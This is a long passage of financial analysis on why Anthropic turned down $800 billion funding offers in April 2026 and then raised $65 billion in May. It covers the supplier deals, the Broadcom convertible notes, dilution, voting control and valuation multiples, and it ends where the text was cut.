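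The February price was plainly out of date by early April, so timing alone isn't a full explanation. When Anthropic (2026) announced new chip capacity from Google and Broadcom that month, it said that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion. It had been $14 billion at the time of Series G. If the price was still negotiable after that announcement, Amazon and Google needed to offer something else in return for such a large discount.

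Amazon, Google and Broadcom could offer computing capacity, which venture funds could not. Amazon's part of the $16.6 billion discount was about $5.5 billion. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon's cloud business at $110 billion through April 2036, so the discount equals a 5% surcharge on that contract. A company short of chips might well accept that, especially if the supplier also promises to finance part of the bill.

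Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its investment is separate from its commercial relationship with Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with the terms of the $20 billion, which becomes available only as Amazon delivers capacity under the commercial contract. The two deals may have separate legal documents, but the companies clearly negotiated each deal with the other in mind.

The suppliers' lack of votes explains very little of the 53% discount. After the listing, their nonvoting shares have the same financial rights as ordinary ones. They generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) describes this form of investment as standard for cloud companies, because it gives them a financial interest without control and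 has usually kept the deals out of formal merger review.

The low price was most likely part of a larger bargain over computing capacity that the companies had largely worked out before the venture offers became public. If so, the sale to suppliers is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought its shares were worth. But Anthropic was willing to sell some shares cheaply to buyers that also supplied chips, so a general reluctance to issue shares can't explain why it refused the venture offers.

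The supplier deals may also explain the delay. An investor who paid the $800 billion price on 15 April would have seen Anthropic sell $15 billion of shares at less than half that price within ten days. Anthropic would have had to disclose the coming sales, and the investor would probably have asked for a lower price or some compensation. Finishing the Amazon and Google deals first was simpler. No report gives this as Anthropic's reason, but it fits the dates well. Google's deal became public on 24 April, and by 29 April Bloomberg was reporting that Anthropic was considering offers above $900 billion.

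### How Broadcom's notes pay the chip rent

Broadcom helps design and supply Google's artificial intelligence chips, called tensor processing units. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes it a quarterly fee. The five-year lease costs $125.2 billion, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

When rent falls due, Anthropic can cover part of it by issuing a note to Broadcom instead of paying cash. The contract does not allow Anthropic to receive cash for the notes. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion this way, about a third of the lease. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can name a financing partner.

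The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest compounds quarterly and is added to the debt rather than paid in cash.

Suppose Anthropic covers $1 billion of rent with a note at 9%, compounded quarterly. The debt grows by 2.25% each quarter, which is $22.5 million in the first quarter and $23.0 million in the second. If Anthropic repays nothing and the note does not convert, it owes $1.093 billion after one year, $1.195 billion after two, and $1.306 billion after three ($1 billion × 1.0225¹²). At 13%, it would owe $1.468 billion after three years.

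The full arrangement would be expensive. If Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of 9% notes every quarter for five years and repaid none until the end, it would owe about $52 billion for $42 billion of rent. A company with $50 billion in the bank has little reason to borrow on those terms while business is good. The notes make more sense as a reserve in case revenue falls short of expectations and Anthropic wants to keep its cash.

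Under the agreement, however, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April, and it may have to add more. The chips were due to arrive from 2027, and Anthropic said in its prospectus that it expected to sell no notes before the IPO. The arrangement reduced how much cash Anthropic would need in later years, but it provided no money to pay bills in spring 2026.

### Why supplier money could not replace a funding round

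Rao wanted capital so that Anthropic could order computing capacity before it knew how much demand it would have. That capital has to be available even if demand falls short, and much of the money from suppliers may not be.

Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets, so Anthropic may lose access to that money if it misses them, which is when it would need the money most. At least under the terms in Amazon's report, Amazon's remaining funds do not depend on Anthropic's sales, but they become available only as Amazon delivers capacity. Broadcom's notes can cover only Broadcom's rent. Anthropic also warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay them.

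Cash from a venture fund would have arrived in one payment, and Anthropic could have spent it on anything. The suppliers' promises were a good way to finance growth that went to plan, but they gave much weaker protection against a bad year. This helps explain why Anthropic could put off a private round in mid-April but still wanted one in May.

### How a rising share price produced an $80.7 billion loss

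Changes in the value of Anthropic's financing instruments also caused most of the $80.7 billion net loss that its S-1 reports for the first half of 2026. These changes accounted for $72.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). The instruments were convertible notes, derivative liabilities (obligations whose size depends on something else, such as the share price), and agreements under which investors pay now for shares they will receive later. The operating loss was only $693 million, and other items made up the remaining $7.7 billion or so.

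Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that the lender can convert into ten shares at a fixed price of $10 each. If the share price is $10, those shares are worth $100, and the company owes about what it borrowed. If the price rises to $25, they are worth $250. A company that carries the note at fair value, meaning its current market value, must then show a debt of $250 and record the extra $150 as a loss. It has paid nothing, and the loss exists only because investors think the business is worth more. When the lender converts the note, the debt disappears and the company issues ten shares.

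Amazon's notes were a much larger example of this. On 31 March Amazon held notes that had cost it about $5.9 billion and were worth $42.2 billion. If their value then rose in line with the share price up to Series H, they gained another $54 billion to $58 billion in the second quarter. That gain would account for at least three-quarters of Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge. Most of the net loss would then have arisen after the April refusal, because investors paid a higher price in May.

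Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, mainly from Anthropic. Most of it came from preferred stock, which the issuing company does not normally revalue, so most of Amazon's gain probably has no matching loss at Anthropic. Gains on the notes stay out of Amazon's profit until the notes convert.

Mowshowitz gives the loss little weight because the notes are in effect already converted. He is right that investors can't use it to judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills. But the loss does reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, because noteholders will receive shares worth far more than the money they lent.

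### The charge that suppliers are funding their own customer

Critics use the term circular financing for deals in which a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports higher sales and, if the customer's valuation rises, a profit on its investment. Both can look like evidence of strong demand for AI, even though some of the money came from the supplier.

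Gains on Anthropic are large enough to distort the suppliers' results. They made up $16.8 billion, or 42%, of Amazon's $39.8 billion pre-tax income in the first quarter of 2026, though Fortune put the share at more than half. In the second quarter, Amazon's non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic, was almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion.

Broadcom depends on Anthropic mainly for sales. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. On that estimate, the notes could finance as much as a full year of Broadcom's sales to Anthropic. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support all this financing.

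The criticism describes Anthropic's business up to June 2026 less well, because customers' payments already covered its running costs, including computing. Anthropic will also have to pay for the later contracts with far more money from customers than from suppliers. The full $25 billion of Amazon's April package would cover only 23% of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon's cloud business, and Broadcom's notes can cover about a third of the chip lease.

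Amazon and Google did not push up Anthropic's valuation in April, since they bought at less than half the price outside investors were offering. Amazon's first-quarter gain followed the Series G round led by GIC and Coatue, neither of which sells chips to Anthropic.

Broadcom responds that outsiders are also willing to lend. On 26 October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone committed to a $63 billion deal (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). A new company will use the financing to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth".

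The deal is weaker evidence than Tan suggests, because Broadcom is taking on much of the risk. The banks are arranging the debt with the first claim on the assets, and Broadcom is supporting the chips' later value up to the amount of that debt. If the chips are worth less than expected, Broadcom may have to cover the shortfall. Blackstone, whose claim ranks behind the banks', appears to be taking more of the risk on the chips and on Anthropic.

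The stronger concern is therefore concentration. If Anthropic's revenue stalls, Amazon could lose sales and the value of its investment at the same time, and Broadcom could lose sales while holding notes that Anthropic struggles to repay. Those losses might make both companies less willing to finance Anthropic further. Anthropic also sells through the cloud companies, whose marketplaces produced 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's position as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

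## Dilution and the gain from waiting for a higher price

Anthropic could afford to wait in April, but selling shares then might still have been the better choice. That depends on how much of the company it would have given up at $800 billion, and how much less it could expect to give up by waiting.

### What Anthropic would have given up at $800 billion

Investors in a funding round receive a share of the company equal to their money divided by the post-money valuation:

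share sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Anthropic sold a 7.9% stake for $30 billion in Series G. At an $800 billion valuation, it could have raised the same sum by selling 3.75%. Since the size of the April offers is unknown, the table also includes figures for $65 billion, the amount Anthropic raised in May.

| New money | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $380 billion post-money (Series G) | 7.9% |
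| $30 billion | $800 billion post-money | 3.75% |
| $65 billion | $800 billion post-money | 8.1% |
| $65 billion | $800 billion pre-money, $865 billion post-money | 7.5% |
| $65 billion | $965 billion post-money (Series H) | 6.7% |

The table lists the larger sum twice at the $800 billion valuation because that April valuation could have been either pre-money or post-money. The $965 billion valuation includes the new investment, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

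Someone who owned 10% of Anthropic would have owned 9.6% after a $30 billion round at $800 billion. After a $65 billion round, they would have owned about 9.2% at the April price and 9.3% at the May price. Because Anthropic raised the $65 billion in May rather than April, its existing shareholders kept an extra 0.8% to 1.4% of the company, worth $7.5 billion to $13.4 billion at the May valuation. That was only about 1% of the $900 billion that their shares were worth.

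Dilution at $800 billion was therefore modest. It was a good reason to refuse only if Anthropic had no use for the money yet, or thought it could soon get a better price.

### When dilution makes shareholders poorer

A shareholder whose percentage falls does not necessarily lose money. Suppose Anthropic is worth $770 billion and sells $30 billion of new shares at an $800 billion post-money valuation. Someone with 10% has $77 billion before the sale. Afterwards they have 9.625% of a company worth $800 billion, because it now has an extra $30 billion in cash, and their stake is still worth $77 billion.

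Now suppose the company is really worth $935 billion before the sale but sells at the same price. With the new money it is worth $965 billion, and the new investors' 3.75% is worth $36.2 billion. They paid $30 billion, so the existing shareholders lost $6.2 billion. The low price caused the loss, and if the price had been too high, the new investors would have lost money instead.

Selling shares at too low a price can still benefit existing shareholders if the company uses the money well. In this example, they come out ahead if the $30 billion adds at least $6.4 billion to the company's value beyond the cash itself, say by securing computing capacity that a competitor would otherwise have taken. Waiting means giving up that added value, which a comparison of percentages leaves out.

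Other deals diluted Anthropic's shareholders at least as much as the rejected offers would have. Amazon and Google invested $15 billion in April at February's share price, which bought them about 3.8% of the company. At an $800 billion valuation, Anthropic could have raised $30 billion from venture investors for roughly the same percentage.

Amazon's older convertible notes could dilute shareholders far more. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 1.94 billion shares in November, or 14.6% of Anthropic, and that full conversion of its notes would raise that to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6%. The 1.54 billion new shares would make up about 10% of the enlarged company. Anthropic could not change this in April 2026, because it had issued the notes when its shares were much cheaper.

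These percentages depend on which shares are counted. If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, the company has about 13.3 billion in total, but a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion. The larger number probably includes employees' stock options and awards as well as the unconverted notes. Using that number, Amazon owns just under 11%, which is consistent with the 12% cap on its stake.

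### Who controlled Anthropic in April 2026

Founders often worry more about their percentage of a company's votes than about their percentage of its value. At Anthropic, the two percentages differed a great deal.

On 14 April, the day Business Insider reported the offers, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's seven-member board. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. The trustees are independent and do not stand to profit from Anthropic. Their job is to balance the company's commercial success with its public mission. New investors could not gain control of the trust's board seats by buying shares.

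Stockholders elected the other directors and voted on matters such as charter changes. The founders could not win those votes alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders each held about 240 million shares at the time of the October filing. Their combined holdings were about an eighth of the shares outstanding after the IPO. Their percentage was somewhat higher in April, before the later share sales, but still far below a majority.

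Amazon and Google owned much larger stakes than any founder, but their shares were nonvoting, so the votes belonged mainly to the founders, employee shareholders, and financial investors such as venture funds. If investors had bought 3.75% of Anthropic in April as ordinary voting shares, they would have received about 5% of the votes, because roughly a fifth of the company's shares had no voting rights.

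Five percent would rarely decide anything, but it could matter in a close vote. Some outside observers also believed that stockholders could override the trust under conditions that Anthropic had not published. The investment contract may have been a bigger risk to control, because investors in private companies often ask for a board seat or a veto over major decisions such as a sale. It is not known whether the April investors asked for either.

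The founders gained firm control only with the IPO. Just before completing the offering, Anthropic was to issue a single Class F share to a company organised by the co-founders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, as Lichtenberg explains. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

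The trust kept its right to elect a board majority through another special share. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees have their own class of stock, with votes on a few matters.

These arrangements gave the founders a possible reason to refuse the April offers. Each new voting share issued before the IPO would slightly reduce their voting power, while shares issued afterwards would not change their 50.1% of the vote. But in May, months before the Class F share existed, Anthropic sold investors a 6.7% stake. Fear of losing votes did not prevent that sale, so it is unlikely to have been the deciding reason for refusing the offers six weeks earlier.

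Selling nonvoting shares was also a simple way for Anthropic to raise money without giving up votes. These shares dilute other shareholders' economic interest but not their ordinary voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A venture fund might have wanted a discount for shares without votes, but with several investors competing to get in, Anthropic was in a good position to ask them to accept such shares.

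### Why a higher price looked likely

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $1 billion at the end of 2024, according to The Next Web, and $9 billion a year later, and then it grew much faster. The table compares run-rate revenue with the price investors paid or offered in 2026.

| | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, February | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
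| Offers, April | $30 billion | about $800 billion | 27 |
| Series H, May | $47 billion | $965 billion | 20.5 |

The May revenue figure appears in *Anthropic’s confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* (Garfinkle, 2026) and in *Anthropic*, an analyst note by PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes (2026).

From February to April, Anthropic's revenue and the valuation investors offered both doubled, so the valuation stayed at 27 times revenue. From April to May, revenue grew by another 57%, but the valuation rose by only 21%. Over the whole period, revenue multiplied by 3.4 and the valuation by 2.5. Revenue growth accounts for more than the entire increase in valuation, because investors paid less per dollar of revenue in May than in February.

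Timing may explain part of the drop in the multiple. On 29 April, Anthropic was already considering offers above $900 billion, Bloomberg Law reported. If revenue grew steadily from early April to late May, the run rate on that date was about $37 billion, and $900 billion was about 24 times that. Investors may have largely settled the price of Series H before the last few weeks of growth. Multiples also normally fall as a company grows, because very fast growth becomes harder to sustain.

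In mid-April Anthropic's managers could not know the May figures, but they could estimate how soon revenue growth would justify a higher valuation. At 27 times revenue, a valuation of $965 billion required a run rate of about $36 billion, 20% more than Anthropic had. Its run rate had more than doubled in the previous two months, and at that pace it would grow by 20% in about two weeks.

Unlike the bidders, Anthropic could follow its sales every day and knew which contracts were about to close. Outsiders had to rely on occasional announcements, such as the one in early April that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year. That number had doubled in less than two months, according to The American Bazaar.

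Anthropic's operating margin was also improving. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, excluding share-based pay and charitable gifts. An investor who bid in mid-April had at best seen accounts for the loss-making first quarter. By the end of May, Anthropic could show new investors two months of second-quarter results.

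### Whether the run-rate figures were reliable

A run rate of $30 billion corresponds to about $2.5 billion of sales in a month. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to the end of March 2026 was only about $8.9 billion, based on the annual and quarterly figures in Parekh's account of the S-1. A valuation of $800 billion was about 90 times that revenue. The multiple of 27 times the run rate makes sense only if the latest month was a fair guide to the following year.

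The run-rate figures that investors saw in April proved cautious compared with the revenue Anthropic later reported. The company reported $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or $18.8 billion at an annual rate. If its run rate had grown by a steady percentage from $9 billion to $30 billion over those three months, it would have averaged about $17.4 billion. For the second quarter, Anthropic reported $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion at an annual rate, well above the $30 billion run rate at the start of the quarter.

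However, those accounts count sales through cloud companies generously. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. Rolfes warned that this would make the valuation look lower relative to sales. Fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. That increase equals about 17% of the half-year's revenue. Subtracting the same share from the revenue used for the April multiple would raise the multiple to about 32.

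The filed fees suggest that OpenAI's chief revenue officer was right about the direction, but that the $8 billion estimate, or 27% of the run rate, was probably too high. The accounting matters more for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI than for the decision to wait. Anthropic used the same method in February, April and May, so its growth over those months was real.

### What shareholders and secondary buyers expected

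Secondary sale prices offer some evidence of what other people thought Anthropic was worth, but the date of each price matters. When Anthropic was holding off investors in mid-April, the latest public figure was Caplight's $688 billion, which was below the offers. Someone who trusted the secondary market would have concluded that $800 billion was a good price and that Anthropic should take it.

Reports of higher valuations appeared within ten days. On 23 April, The Next Web (2026) reported a claim by Jesse Leimgruber, a start-up founder who owned Anthropic shares, that a "very prominent growth fund" had offered to buy at a valuation of $1.05 trillion. The next day, Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported a valuation of about $1 trillion on Forge Global, another marketplace for private shares, citing Forge's chief executive, Kelly Rodriques.

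Both men gain from high prices, Leimgruber as an owner and Rodriques as the head of a company that sells access to such shares. The business also can't have become 45% more valuable in ten days. Caplight and Forge may calculate their figures differently, and news of the $800 billion offers probably led buyers to bid more. If so, the April reports helped cause the higher prices that later made the refusal look wise.

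A shortage of sellers also inflated the prices, since a few eager buyers can then set the valuation of the whole company. In July the implied valuation reached $1.2 trillion, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported that brokers saw almost no sellers. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (2026) points out that many buyers in these markets have no right to see the company's accounts. They were bidding largely on reputation and leaked figures.

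Despite these faults, the late-April prices were roughly accurate. A month later, professional investors with access to Anthropic's accounts invested at a valuation of $965 billion, slightly below the $1 trillion on Forge. Secondary-market prices gave Anthropic good reason to keep holding out in the two weeks after 14 April, but they can't explain its refusal on that day.

In early February, Anthropic was arranging a tender offer that would let employees sell shares to investors at a fixed price, valuing the company at $350 billion or more (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026)). Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of stock, but employees sold less because they preferred to keep their shares until the IPO, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources*.

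Employees, who knew the company best, thus expected its shares to be worth more than they were at a $350 billion valuation. But by the spring, outsiders were paying about twice that price, so employees did not need any special insight to hold on. Their choice fits with a general mood of patience inside Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether they would have sold at $800 billion.

### Waiting as a bet

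Suppose Anthropic needs $30 billion. If it raises the money now, at a post-money valuation of $800 billion, it has to sell 3.75% of the company. If it waits six weeks, its post-money valuation will be either $965 billion, the actual May figure, or $600 billion, a figure invented for the case where something goes wrong. It would then have to sell 3.11% at the higher valuation or 5% at the lower one.

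If p is the chance of the higher price, a company that waits sells an average of 3.11p + 5(1 − p) percent of itself. This equals 3.75% when p is 0.66, so waiting reduces the expected dilution only if the chance of the higher price is above about two in three. The threshold is that high because waiting would reduce Anthropic's dilution by only 0.64 percentage points if the price rose but increase it by 1.25 points if the price fell.

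If dilution is measured in dollars instead of percentage points, waiting breaks even at a 55% chance of the higher price instead of two in three. Each percentage point is worth more when the company is worth more, so the 0.64 points saved at $965 billion are worth $6.2 billion and the 1.25 points lost at $600 billion are worth $7.5 billion. The dollar measure is the better test for shareholders who care about their wealth, while the two-in-three figure suits founders who want to keep as large a percentage of the company as possible.

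The result depends heavily on how bad the bad case is:

| Valuation if things go wrong | Chance of $965 billion needed, counting percentages | Chance needed, counting dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | 46% | 38% |
| $600 billion | 66% | 55% |
| $400 billion | 85% | 71% |

These thresholds are the same for a $65 billion round, since both the possible gain and the possible loss grow with the amount.

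The example makes waiting look worse than it was for Anthropic. It leaves out the most ordinary outcome, in which little changes in six weeks, investors still offer a valuation of about $800 billion, and Anthropic loses almost nothing by waiting. It also assumes that Anthropic must raise the money even if the price has collapsed. With about $50 billion in the bank, the company could have postponed the round again and ordered less computing capacity in the meantime.

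Waiting would have been a mistake only if Anthropic's valuation had fallen substantially within weeks, while its revenue was growing faster than almost any company's ever had. At the late May run rate of $47 billion, the valuation would have dropped below $800 billion only if investors had cut the multiple of revenue from 27 to below 17. That could have happened, but the chance was probably less than one in three. Waiting a few weeks was a good bet, given what Anthropic's managers probably knew in April.

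The gain from successfully waiting on a $30 billion round was also fairly small, at $6.2 billion, or less than 1% of the company's value. If the delay had caused Anthropic to lose an important computing contract, that could easily have wiped out the gain. There is no sign that this happened, since Anthropic signed with Amazon during those weeks.

### The case for taking the money

An investor might reply that $800 billion was already a very good price. In June, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic was worth between $550 billion and $875 billion if its business developed roughly as expected. The April offers were near the top of that range, and the Series H price was above it. On that estimate, the April offers were at least fair, and existing shareholders would have lost nothing if Anthropic had accepted them.

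Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would have to generate $120 billion to $135 billion in cash a year by 2030 to justify a $965 billion valuation. The calculation assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. A cash flow of $135 billion would then make the company worth $135 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or $1.5 trillion, in 2030. Discounted by 12% a year for four years, that is about $950 billion today. To generate that much cash a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, at least seven times its June run rate.

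The estimates depend heavily on margins. Rolfes valued Anthropic at only $180 billion to $290 billion if it kept less than 35 cents of each dollar of revenue after computing and other direct costs. In the first quarter of 2026, it kept about 29 cents after paying for computing. In mid-April, the most recent completed quarter therefore fit the pessimistic case, and accepting an offer at an $800 billion valuation would have moved much of the risk onto the new investors. Anthropic kept about 52 cents in the second quarter, but it could not have been sure of that in advance.

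Investors' opinion of AI companies can also change quickly. At the end of 2025, buyers outnumbered sellers in the secondary market for OpenAI shares. In the first quarter of 2026 there were five sellers for every buyer, according to Caplight figures cited by The Next Web, even though OpenAI closed the largest private funding round in history that quarter. If investors could lose enthusiasm for the best-known company in the industry within three months, they could have lost it for Anthropic too. A general fall in technology shares would also have reduced their interest in Anthropic, however well Claude was selling.

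Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which began after Anthropic had raised its $65 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI because users disliked some of its new models, and mentions a possible summer lull in demand. Parekh reports that by late October, some investors who had talked about a $2 trillion valuation were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Those figures were still about twice the April offers, but the drop shows how much one weaker quarter could lower the price.

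## How the refusal became a $65 billion round six weeks later

Anthropic held out for about two weeks. By the end of April it was collecting bids, by mid-May it had agreed a price with four investment firms, and on 28 May it announced Series H. The price was higher than in mid-April, but almost all of the increase came before serious talks began.

### From 14 April to 28 May

In late April Anthropic gave investors who wanted shares 48 hours to submit the size of their offer, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*. Clara Vydyanath, a former head of investments at Hiive, a marketplace for private shares, told Garfinkle such an open call is rare. Normally a company settles most allocations in private before the wider market hears about the round.

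On 29 April Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic was weighing offers above $900 billion. The same day TechCrunch reported several pre-emptive offers for a round of about $50 billion at $850 billion to $900 billion. TechCrunch expected Anthropic to decide at a board meeting in May, as Rooprai and Arámburo relayed for Reuters. "Pre-emptive" usually describes offers made before a company asks for bids, but Anthropic had asked for them. Most likely, unsolicited offers kept arriving and Anthropic responded by asking everyone to bid at once, which let it compare the offers.

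The Financial Times reported on 8 May that Anthropic wanted up to $50 billion at a valuation of roughly $900 billion and expected to close within two months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic approaches $1 trillion valuation as revenue grows fivefold*. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported that the round would be at least $30 billion and that there was no term sheet yet. The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to raise $30bn at a $900bn valuation* took this to mean the round had shrunk.

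By 15 May the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had agreed terms to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion pre-money valuation, with four lead investors each contributing at least $2 billion (summarised in Quartz, 2026). A later Bloomberg story, carried by The Edge Singapore, reported that commitments exceeded the $30 billion target.

| Date in 2026 | New money | Valuation | Stage | Source |
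|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | about $50 billion | $850 billion to $900 billion | offers received | Rooprai and Arámburo, citing TechCrunch |
| 8 May | up to $50 billion | about $900 billion | talks under way | The Decoder, citing the Financial Times |
| 12 May | at least $30 billion | above $900 billion pre-money | no term sheet | Bloomberg |
| 15 May | $30 billion | $900 billion pre-money | main terms agreed | Quartz, citing the Financial Times |
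| 28 May | $65 billion | $900 billion pre-money | announced | Anthropic |

The reported size of the round varied considerably, while the valuation stayed at about $900 billion for a month. The $30 billion figure was evidently a minimum.

Quartz reported that Rao, the finance chief, had been talking to potential investors for only two weeks when the terms leaked. That is very fast for a round this large, but several investors already knew the company. Dragoneer and Sequoia, for example, had invested in its Series G three months earlier.

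### The terms of Series H

Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion pre-money. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. GIC and Coatue, which had led Series G, were among six co-leads, and Anthropic named eighteen other significant investors. If each of the four leads put in about $2 billion, as Bloomberg's sources expected, together they supplied about an eighth of the total.

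The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. Anthropic called them "strategic infrastructure partners" and said the relationships would help it expand its computing capacity reliably. It did not disclose how much they invested or whether they promised it any chips.

The $65 billion included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. New commitments therefore came to $50 billion, the figure TechCrunch had reported in April.

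That $15 billion was probably separate from the $15 billion that Amazon and Google paid in April, although Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, treated Amazon's part as the investment it announced that month. EconoTimes reports that Amazon bought another $5 billion of shares in Series H, and if the round had included the April payments, almost $16 billion of Anthropic's first-half financing would have no obvious source. Anthropic did not say who supplied the remaining $10 billion of cloud-company money.

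The announcement listed three uses for the funds: safety and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), more computing capacity, and expanding products and partnerships. It did not give an amount for each. Of the three, only computing is prominent in the outside reporting. Tanna (2026), in *Anthropic weighs fundraising for near $1 trillion valuation, FT reports*, relayed that the money was for a major expansion of capacity.

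### What changed in six weeks

The most direct evidence about the delay is in the Financial Times story of 8 May. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that Rao deliberately delayed the round until Anthropic had secured computing deals with SpaceX, Google, Broadcom and Amazon, and a new partnership with private equity firms.

The dates mostly support this. Rijo found that the Broadcom agreement took effect on 31 March, so that financing was not delaying anything. But on 14 April the Amazon and Google announcements were still six and ten days away. The SpaceX contract and the private equity partnership were in place by 8 May. The partnership was presumably the $1.5 billion joint venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and two other firms, which will deploy Claude in companies that private equity firms own. Anthropic asked for bids around the time it finished its deals with Amazon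 and Google, and Rao's talks with investors began around the start of May.

The claim warrants caution, partly because the story appeared during the negotiations, when it suited Anthropic to look as if it had chosen when to raise money. The Decoder does not say whether the claim came from Rao, a colleague or an investor. A finance chief can also delay a round without having planned one in detail.

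Still, signing the contracts first makes sense. In mid-April a new investor had to guess whether Anthropic could get enough chips to keep growing, and Anthropic had to guess how large its bills would be. Three weeks later both had firmer answers. The order also fits the earlier suggestion that Anthropic wanted to finish selling cheap shares to Amazon and Google before selling expensive ones to anyone else, although the Financial Times report, as relayed, does not mention that motive.

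By then Anthropic urgently needed more computing capacity. The Decoder wrote on 8 May that shortages had disrupted customers' operations in recent weeks. At the end of April the White House opposed giving more users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. One reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without slowing the government's own use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round*.

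Rao explained how the company divides scarce capacity in a 13 May interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Model development gets a fixed minimum, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Anthropic's own staff also use the models heavily, and he estimated that the capacity they take up could bring in billions of dollars in revenue. He wanted to plan for the upper end of possible demand, which is expensive, and he said that "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business."

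The money Anthropic raised in May could do little to relieve that month's shortage of computing capacity, since much of the new capacity would arrive only in later years. The SpaceX contract was an exception because it covered a data centre that already existed. The shortage affected the round mainly by pushing Anthropic to place larger orders. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) described a reported $200 billion, five-year agreement with Google as a change of strategy for a company that had been relatively frugal. The Next Web argued that a funding round would let Anthropic buy capacity beyond what its partners had allotted.

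Revenue also grew quickly. On 8 May the Financial Times reported a run rate of close to $45 billion, 50% higher than in early April. Sources connect this growth to investors' eagerness, so it helps explain why the bids rose from $800 billion to $900 billion. It does much less to explain why Anthropic accepted, because a company growing that fast had just as good a reason to wait another six weeks.

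Product releases are a weaker explanation for the change. The Next Web credits Mythos with drawing in investors, but Anthropic unveiled it on 7 April, a week before the first reports of the offers. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the day it announced Series H. Investors had already committed their money by then. No source connects that release, or Opus 4.7 in April, to the decision to raise.

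The stock market listing had also come closer. In mid-April, Bloomberg had already mentioned October as a possible date, but TechCrunch's sources now said the round might be the last private one. Caproasia's *United States AI Research Startup Anthropic Files for United States IPO* (2026) appeared on 2 June, five days after the Series H announcement.

Part of the delay may have been ordinary procedure. Selling tens of billions of dollars in shares normally requires the board's approval, and the first board meeting that any report connects with the question was in May.

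### How much better the May deal was

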